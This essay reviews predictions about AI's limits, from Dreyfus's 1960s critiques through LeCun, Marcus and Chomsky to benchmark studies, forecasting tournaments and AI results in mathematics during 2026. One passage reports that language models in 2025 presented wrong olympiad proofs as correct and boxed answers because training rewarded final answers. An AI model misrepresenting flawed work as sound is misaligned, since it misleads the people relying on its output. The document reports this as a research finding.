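3. The epistemological assumption is that, whatever people actually do, someone can write formal rules that reproduce it. Dreyfus replied that which rule to apply depends on the context, and that a computer would need a further rule to recognise the context, and so on without end.
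4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer can hand to a machine one by one. Dreyfus replied that facts get their significance from situations. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in surgery and another in a fight.

The first two assumptions are about people. Dreyfus accepted that even if both were false, someone might still build an intelligent machine that worked differently from people. His case against AI therefore depends mostly on the other two.

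### What he saw and what he inferred

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Much of it is abuse, but it usefully separates three claims: that digital computers have a limit in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. The programs of the day were evidence for stagnation. Dreyfus based the claim of a limit in principle on a theory of human skill, and he needed both the programs and the theory to argue that the limit was close.

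The theory is easiest to see in chess. Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through possible moves. Programs also worked through moves, but Dreyfus was more interested in how the player noticed the rook. He thought the whole board had drawn the player's attention to it, without the player checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness, the influence of things we are aware of but not attending to.

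Dreyfus thought programs lacked two other abilities. People can tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they can leave words as vague as the occasion allows. "Stand near me" may mean right up against the speaker when said to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos.

Dreyfus's in-principle argument was that a digital computer accepts only separate, unambiguous items of information, but in ordinary life nobody can list everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse considers its age, jockey and past results, but it could also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and if it ignored some, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

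Papert replied that people overlook things too, and that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. He also complained that Dreyfus never asked how big or fast a computer was, and that his theory had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With only five choices per move, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences, so a computer that examined a million a second would need three years to choose a move. The error mattered because Dreyfus was using the claim to explain why computers could play checkers well but not chess.

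Papert was also right about effort. The experiments that Dreyfus counted as failures had taken less programming than creating a new computer language does. By the reasoning applied earlier to Kurzweil's critics, even a feasible task would very likely remain unsolved after so little work, so the failures were only weak evidence that the tasks were infeasible.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with a phrase from his 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus answered indignantly that this was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

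Dreyfus was right that he had not said computers could never play chess. His sentence is in the present tense, and elsewhere in the paper he called one of his main difficulties with chess "only a practical objection", since in principle a machine could calculate the whole game. But Papert fairly asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. Dreyfus had used the poor play of existing programs as evidence that the boundary was near. If their poor play only reflected the state of programming in 1965, it was not evidence of a nearby boundary.

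In 1972 Dreyfus did make a forecast, about the chess program Mac Hack. He admitted that it had beaten him, "a rank amateur", but wrote that it seemed to have "reached a point of saturation". It had lost every tournament game for two years, which he thought was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers. But chess programs kept improving, and by 1983 one had earned the rank of master in the United States.

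### What learned systems did to the argument

Dreyfus studied programs whose rules had been written by people, but his conclusion covered digital computers in general. He wrote that significant progress on the rest of intelligence would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. He listed translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising varied and distorted patterns among the things digital computers could not do. Digital computers now do all three. Language models correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box, and new sentences of the same kind.

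Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers. A switch in a digital computer is either on or off, but he was wrong to infer that each switch, or each number the computer stores, must stand for a definite fact. In a neural network trained on text, a single connection strength usually means little on its own. The network represents the word "pen" as a long list of numbers, and the surrounding words shift those numbers towards the meaning "playpen" or "biro". Nobody has given it a table of toy box sizes to search. Dreyfus had said that people take account of countless things without checking them one by one, and a digital program was now doing something at least superficially similar.

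Dreyfus came close to seeing this possibility. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer whose individual components would not carry out "simple, easily described functions". That describes a neural network fairly well, but both Shannon and Dreyfus expected it to require a new type of machine. Dreyfus knew that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain, but he set this aside because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. In 1972 he also left open whether a computer might start out like a child and learn, though he suspected that learning needed the same human abilities as mature intelligence.

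Papert did no better here. He described two kinds of extremists, those who followed Dreyfus and romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organizing or "merely unintelligible". Yet developers of large language models start with random connection strengths, let training organize them, and cannot explain much of the result.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

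Neural networks became popular again in the 1980s. In an article for the journal *Daedalus*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described the history of AI as a rivalry between a school that manipulated symbols and relied on logic and one that simulated the interactions of neurons and relied on statistics and learning.

The brothers had more sympathy for the second school, but they doubted that it would escape the problem of common sense, because any set of examples can be generalised in countless ways. They thought that a network might require human needs and a human-like body to generalise as people do.

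Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, criticized AI researchers who broadly agreed with him. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who influenced much of Dreyfus's thinking, held that people mostly cope with things by using them, without first forming a picture of them. The researchers had tried to build machines on this principle, but Dreyfus thought they still had no way to make things matter to a machine as they matter to people, short of modelling the human brain and body in great detail. In 2012 he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. He died in 2017, a year before the first modern large language models appeared.

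This later argument has held up less well than his attack on hand-written rules. Language models have no bodies and never get hungry, yet they group and interpret things much as people do. A defender of Dreyfus can reply, as Dembski could, that people wrote the text the models learned from, but Dreyfus had not expected a machine to pick up so much of human experience from text.

People who defend Dreyfus today tend to fall back on a different point. As Brey summarises the RAND evaluation, Dreyfus granted that computers could solve certain specific types of problem, but found no insight into intelligence itself. One can say the same of a language model, however many types of problem it solves. But this defence means giving up unsolved problems as evidence, just as Dembski would have had to give up his list, and in 1965 Dreyfus was willing to count them.

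Dreyfus's practical advice gets less attention. The article *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, in the journal *AI & Society*, recalls that he thought nothing could be done "directly" to build machines with human-like intelligence. He wanted researchers to aim for a partnership in which computers did the formal work. He wrote that a chess player who could pick out the interesting part of the board and leave a machine to count out the variations would be a formidable opponent. People began playing chess this way in the late 1990s, and for some years the best teams could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add.

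## Tests that language models failed and later passed

Critics of large language models have had an advantage over Dreyfus because they could question the models directly and publish the answers. Between 2020 and 2023, several of them argued that such models would never be able to do certain things, based on what the models of the day got wrong or seemed bound to get wrong. Four of these arguments are specific enough to check.

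### What a machine can learn from text

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made the most careful of the four arguments in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separated the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they treated as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. In their account, understanding someone means working out what the person is communicating from the expression used. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so it sees expressions but not what speakers use them to communicate. They concluded that such a system "cannot in principle" learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

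They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

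Bender and Koller tried GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in the octopus's place. It answered the plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, one continuation recommended punching the bear and running to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

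"Climbing towards NLU", published in July 2020, argued that simple addition was beyond any model trained only on text. This prediction had already failed. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. After seeing a few worked examples, it got two-digit additions right every time, though it got only about a quarter of four-digit ones right.

Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this is weaker evidence against the argument from principle, because Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than form, such as from text paired with photographs. Developers now train models on pictures, on people's ratings of answers and on code that the models run, so hardly any widely used model is a pure language model in their sense.

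Some programs had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. Bender and Koller also admitted that if these programs became as good as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added, much as Dreyfus's defenders do, that perhaps accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other. They wrote that to keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Language models have finite memories, yet they answer questions that nobody has asked before. Either they have learned some meaning, or a machine can give sensible replies without meaning or an infinite list.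 Bender has not changed her mind, and still defends the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that she, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument about physical knowledge in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because everybody knows it. He concluded, without reporting a test of any particular model, that no model would ever learn it from text, however powerful. He also said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, but that machines would undoubtedly surpass people in every domain some day. His objection was to training them on text, and he hoped to train them on video instead.

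By March 2023 GPT-4 could answer questions like this about physical objects. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces one that asks how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they stay up, and GPT-4 began by laying the book flat as a base. Its answers were still unreliable. The xcorr blog post *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) reports that it was easy to get the model to say "outrageous things" about everyday objects. Current models correctly answer LeCun's question and new variations on it.

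LeCun may have been right that no book states that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but a fact can follow from many sentences even if none of them states it. People write about waiters who bump into tables and spill the wine, and about lorries that carry loads up hills.

His later argument compares amounts of data. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and so has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. He put the text for training a language model at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which is a fiftieth as much data and would take a person 170,000 years to read. However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Blind children also acquire common sense, and a child who stares at a wall for a minute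 receives over a gigabyte and learns very little, whereas people usually write down what they thought worth noticing.

### The wall and the stubborn man

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 *Nautilus* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, opens with a prediction that overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus wrote in 2022 that it had not replaced a single radiologist.

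Marcus's best-known example came from GPT-3. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had devised 157 tests of common sense. OpenAI refused them access to the model, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports that he ran most of them twice, once with the model always giving its most probable continuation and once with some randomness. In one test, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ended with "so you", and GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

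Grape juice is harmless, so GPT-3 answered the question badly. But it was predicting how the text would continue, and a passage that dwells on an odd drink and a blocked nose sounds rather like the start of a murder mystery. Developers trained later models to answer questions, and these models get it right.

The essay mainly criticized scaling, which means making networks bigger and feeding them more data. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". He cited DeepMind's research on models larger than GPT-3, where size had begun to help less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program that manipulated symbols by rule beat the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus doubted deep learning on its own rather than machines in general,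 and he wanted hybrids that combined neural networks with symbol manipulation.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year and four days after the essay appeared. Models have since improved enormously at reasoning and common sense, and now do mathematical research. If there was a wall in 2022, it was not where Marcus put it. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That fairly describes much of it, but leaves out its warning that progress might already be slowing. Two years after the essay, Marcus wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He has a better case on hybrid systems, because many AI systems now run programs, use calculators and send proofs to separate checkers, all of which manipulate symbols by rule.

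The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay of 8 March 2023, that programs like ChatGPT had "ineradicable defects". They allowed that machines might one day match human minds, but not through this kind of machine learning. They argued that such a program could describe or predict an apple's fall, but could not explain that the apple would not have fallen without gravity.

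They also discussed the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means there is no point in talking to John. They thought a program might well misread it as saying that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means John ate something. They did not report testing this on a program. GPT-4, which came out six days later, could interpret the sentence correctly and explain why the apple falls.

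"The False Promise of ChatGPT" prints only one trial, a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT summarised both sides and offered no opinion, and the essay attributes this "moral indifference" to a lack of intelligence. Yet it had just explained that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what the model could contribute to controversial discussions. If a company trains a model not to give opinions, the lack of an opinion is evidence of the company's policy.

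They also wrote that, for these programs, languages no human could learn are as easy to learn as real ones. This claim was easier to test properly. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on scrambled versions of it. The models learned real English more easily. Some linguists object that the scrambled versions were the wrong impossible languages to test.

### Passing a test that everyone has read

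The critics' best reply is that all these examples had been published by the time later models passed. A model may have learned the answer to the grape juice question without learning anything about drinks.

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell gives two reasons to doubt that a high test score shows the ability being tested. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on newer ones. An earlier neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but partly by looking for rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions and would not help it when a doctor took the photograph without one.

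One way to find out is to alter the questions, as researchers at Apple did in 2024 with a popular set of primary-school arithmetic problems. In one, which Mitchell quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The size is irrelevant, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such irrelevant details lowered the score of every model the researchers tried, in the worst case by 65 per cent. The numbers in a school exercise are normally needed for the answer, and the models had evidently relied in part on that pattern.

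Models from 2026 do much better on altered questions than earlier models did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested models on new questions and several variants of each, with different names, order or layout but the same logic. For the twelve best models, scores on the originals and the variants differed by at most 4.5 percentage points. The models could not have memorised the originals, because nobody had published them.

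The model still sometimes solved the familiar version of a puzzle that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes accounted for 8 per cent of its wrong answers, and only 9 per cent of all its answers were wrong, so they occurred in fewer than one in a hundred answers. Although training on the test can explain a model's correct answer about grape juice, it can't explain success on this many new questions.

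### Easy questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar questions. The tasks include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, following a simple rule for rearranging symbols, and naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The researchers chose questions that people would find easy and would be shocked to see a leading AI model get wrong. They kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

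Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. The best five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then used a stricter measure, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

Part of this drop follows from arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes were random, it would be right 16 times in a row only 70 per cent of the time (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It does much better than that because its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. This makes the model easier to rely on for people who know which questions those are.

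People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them solved. People answered 90.8 per cent of the remaining questions correctly, so the best models beat the average person at questions chosen partly because models had failed them. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question 16 times. If people's errors were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time, but their errors probably cluster too.

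People and models fail at different things, however. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. An AI model sorted the errors, so this figure is approximate. People found the pictures easiest and logical deduction hardest, while models almost never failed at deduction. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better.

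Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its score on the strict measure from 55 to 98 per cent in mathematics, but only from 67 to 70 per cent in vision. Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), has 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models got 65.6 per cent of them right within three tries.

Mitchell calls this uneven pattern "jagged intelligence". A person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, so an employer can learn a good deal from a few exam results. An AI's success on one problem is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks machines lack a body and things to care about, and she attributes the unevenness partly to this. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

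The figures from *Humanity's First Exam* support her description better than her explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8 points lower on questions with pictures than on text-only questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower. Neither model has a body, so lacking one can't explain the difference between them. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, raised the strict score from 50 to 74 per cent. Predicting that models will never count coffee mugs reliably would repeat the mistake about three plus five.

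### Claims that lasted

LeCun and Marcus still think that language models are the wrong approach. LeCun has left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars and builds systems that learn to predict the physical world. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He told MIT Technology Review that human-level AI will come, but from other methods and not within two years. That summer, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" with signals such as video from industrial sensors.

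Unlike the claim about the table, nobody can refute this one by typing a sentence into a chatbot. The weakness with pictures gives it some support, though "useless" is far too strong for still images, where the best model got 90 per cent of the groups entirely right. The errors also differ from those LeCun predicted in 2022, since models may miscount the cups but correctly answer that the cup moves with the table.

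Marcus has also moved away from single examples, or says they were never the point. In 2019 he collected silly answers from GPT-2. LeCun, who then disagreed with him, replied that they only showed a machine failing at mathematics it had not been trained to do. Marcus answers in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that the problem was the lack of a robust model of how events unfold, and that he stands by this "100%".

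The claim that has held up best in Marcus's 2022 essay is a more modest one, that deep learning works best where rough results are enough and mistakes do little harm. Four years later, the best models still fail now and then at things a child can do, and they show weak judgement on open-ended tasks.

A claim like this is easier to defend than a claim that models will never do something, because a single success doesn't refute it. Unless the critic gives a number, perhaps nothing can refute it, since people are unreliable too. A model that misreads 2 per cent of invoices will get 20 wrong at a firm with a thousand. Whether that matters depends on how many the firm's clerks get wrong and how quickly someone notices the errors.

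Claims about what a test measures have lasted because they don't depend on how good the models are. Mitchell points out that exams for people are designed on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books. That was a reason to doubt what GPT-4's exam results showed in 2023, and it applies equally to a model that gets every question right.

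## Forecasts about AI in mathematics

People who said that language models would never do something rarely gave a date or a probability, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. In mathematics, several people gave both, and most of the outcomes are now known.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests. A model has to work out each answer instead of picking one from a list. The best system at the time got 6.9 per cent right. At least one person told the group that the collection was pointless because the problems were too far beyond any machine, and Steinhardt was somewhat worried about this himself.

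That August he started a forecasting contest with prize money. Professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best score any system would reach on MATH and three other tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first predictions with the results. The forecasters had expected 12.7 per cent on MATH, but the best score was 50.3 per cent, reached by Google's Minerva model.

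Google published this result on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it published a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better. But the forecasters had expected a score only slightly above 50 per cent in June 2025, so progress they expected to take about four years took less than one. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the score for 2026, and it gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3 per cent.

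The forecasters did not underestimate everything. Progress at recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool a machine was somewhat slower than they expected.

One reader of Steinhardt's article pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH when the contest began. The reader also recalled that the best score on another test, Lambada, rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Since so little effort had gone into the 6.9 per cent score on MATH, forecasters should have been very unsure about the next score, but they expected another low one.

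Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best score that month was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his range. He had listed the ways models might improve and guessed how much each would add. Most of those improvements happened, though he had forgotten that developers would also train bigger models on more data.

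### An Olympiad medal at 2.3 per cent

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts, tried to persuade each other where they disagreed, and then forecast again. The organisers found no link between how accurate people were about the next few years and their views on the risk of human extinction.

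By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had been too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
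| The score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, who write full proofs for six problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

Events with a probability of 2.3 per cent happen now and then, so one such miss proves little. The four outcomes were related, since rapid improvement in language models was enough to bring about all of them. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters would have been giving all four together a chance of about one in 32,000. As it was, the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, and it was much the same mistake as in 2021. In the first round, around the time Minerva reached 50 per cent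 on MATH, they were 95 per cent sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55 per cent.

Technology does not always move faster than forecasters expect. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, and it would have been useless for the MATH benchmark. Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete also rely on the assumption that current trends will continue.

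### Olympiad proofs in March 2025

Four months before the gold medals, language models were very bad at olympiad proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before the solutions could have got into any training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the proofs out of 7, with two judges for each problem. None of the first six models averaged more than 2 points out of 42.

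People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. They skipped crucial steps as "trivial", or generalized a pattern to all numbers after checking a few small ones. They also gave boxed final answers to problems that asked only for a proof.

Petrov and colleagues traced the boxed answers to training. Developers had been rewarding models for correct final answers, and a program can find an answer more easily if the model puts it in a box. This training rewards the right number even if the argument for it is bad. It was therefore a plausible cause of at least some of the failures, and developers could change it, much as engineers in 1950 could add storage.

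*Proof or Bluff?* described "current" models as far from capable of rigorous olympiad reasoning, which was accurate in March and out of date by July. There was a hint of this in a later version of the paper, to which the researchers added five more models. The original DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had averaged 2.0 points, and its May update averaged 12.6, or 30 per cent, the best result of all. (By May the problems had been public for two months, so the update may have had some help.)

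### The bet between Litt and Besiroglu

Also in March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made fun of AI hype on social media. He wrote that AI would smell flowers for you better than you ever could, and "It'll be the flower too." Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, proposed a bet.

In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, Besiroglu (2025) described his bet that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI would have to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

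Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. At these three-to-one odds, Litt would break even on average if the AI had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, since 0.25 × 750 = 0.75 × 250. So presumably Litt thought the chance was lower than that and Besiroglu thought it was higher.

In Be Giant's August 2026 interview *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt recalled telling Besiroglu that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. He had also thought it quite likely that AI would be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030, but he doubted that it would write one alone by then.

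In February 2026 he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI announced that an early version of its next model, Astra, had solved ten problems. It said nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

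A few days later Litt conceded, more than three years early. He acknowledged that the condition had not been met, but he expected it to be met very soon. His concession was therefore another forecast, and a more credible one than most, since he was the judge and it cost him $750.

Litt gave two reasons for having been wrong. In 2025 the models already "knew everything" but were not doing very good mathematics. A person with that much knowledge almost certainly would be, so the models seemed to be missing some abilities. They then acquired some of these more easily than he had expected, and he found that others were unnecessary. The models still lacked many of the skills that mathematicians use, but they were so far ahead of people in other ways that they could make up for it.

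Many arguments from the limits of present machines assume that a machine must do a job the way people do it. A critic notices that people use a certain skill, finds that machines lack it, and concludes that machines won't be able to do the job. Even if machines never acquire the skill, the conclusion is wrong if they can do the job another way. Deep Blue never acquired a chess master's ability to judge a position at a glance, but its fast search made up for that.

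Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar case. In January 2026, its author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on a closer look the author found it somewhat more ambiguous.

### From one solved problem to hundreds

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* said that no single AI result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". The next month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry.

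In September, OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid, can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid. Whether these equations can break down is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI used at least $15 million worth of computing, and its solution built on an approach that human mathematicians had developed.

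On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release:

- OpenAI fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.
- For 42 per cent there was a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.
- OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which is normal in research mathematics.
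- Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false.

OpenAI fully solved only roughly 6 per cent of the about 4,000 problems it had tried, but these were problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. They included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can improve even slightly on existing approximations. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought another of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

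The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile drafted a 900-page proof without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, people were closer to a proof without AI than almost anyone had thought.

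In December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, and that this had no precedent in the history of science. The closest parallel djbinder could suggest was the experience of professional Go players after the program AlphaGo beat the best of them. The parallel is limited because Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines get, while a theorem needs to be proved only once.

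### Aaronson and the moving bar

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, responded to the Navier–Stokes result by recalling what he and his colleagues used to say about AI. In about 2006, according to *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), many of them thought it wildly implausible that AI would take over the world without warning. They said there would be signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Millennium problem, and added, "Wake me up when *that* happens!"

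By September 2026 Aaronson thought it had happened. He described a "shell game" in which people who once denied that AI would do something insist afterwards that nobody ever denied it, then pick something AI hasn't done yet and promise to reconsider when it does. He refused to do this. He called his new position the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the facts of 2026, and said he had been wrong about how much AI would matter in his lifetime.

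He is right that people learn nothing from a test if they throw it out as soon as a machine passes it, but it may still have been a bad test. In 2006 a Millennium problem seemed a good choice because any person who can solve one is extremely intelligent, and people expected the same of a machine. Litt had made a similar assumption on a smaller scale, that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any *Annals* paper, and he now says that this is "definitely not true". Someone can therefore accept that AI has passed the test and also think it was the wrong test, as long as they say what the right one is before the next result comes in.

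Aaronson concluded that the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", giving the example that he still has to unload the dishwasher. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects much faster progress in AI generally, largely because of what happened in mathematics. Whether they are right depends on how much mathematics resembles other work.

### Theorems and understanding

When Litt conceded, he said that the high-quality work the models were doing was "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and that this might change within a year. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so that share is now larger, but the work still consists largely of answering questions that somebody else has already stated precisely.

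In April, before the big results, David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, made a more general argument in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). The essay opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis illustrated this with one of his own best theorems. The proof took only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of roughly that kind ought to exist, and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other people.

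Mathematicians give their best jobs to whoever proves the hardest theorems, and Bessis wrote that definitions are "worth zero points". He feared that AI could destroy mathematics as a profession while barely affecting the most important part of the subject.

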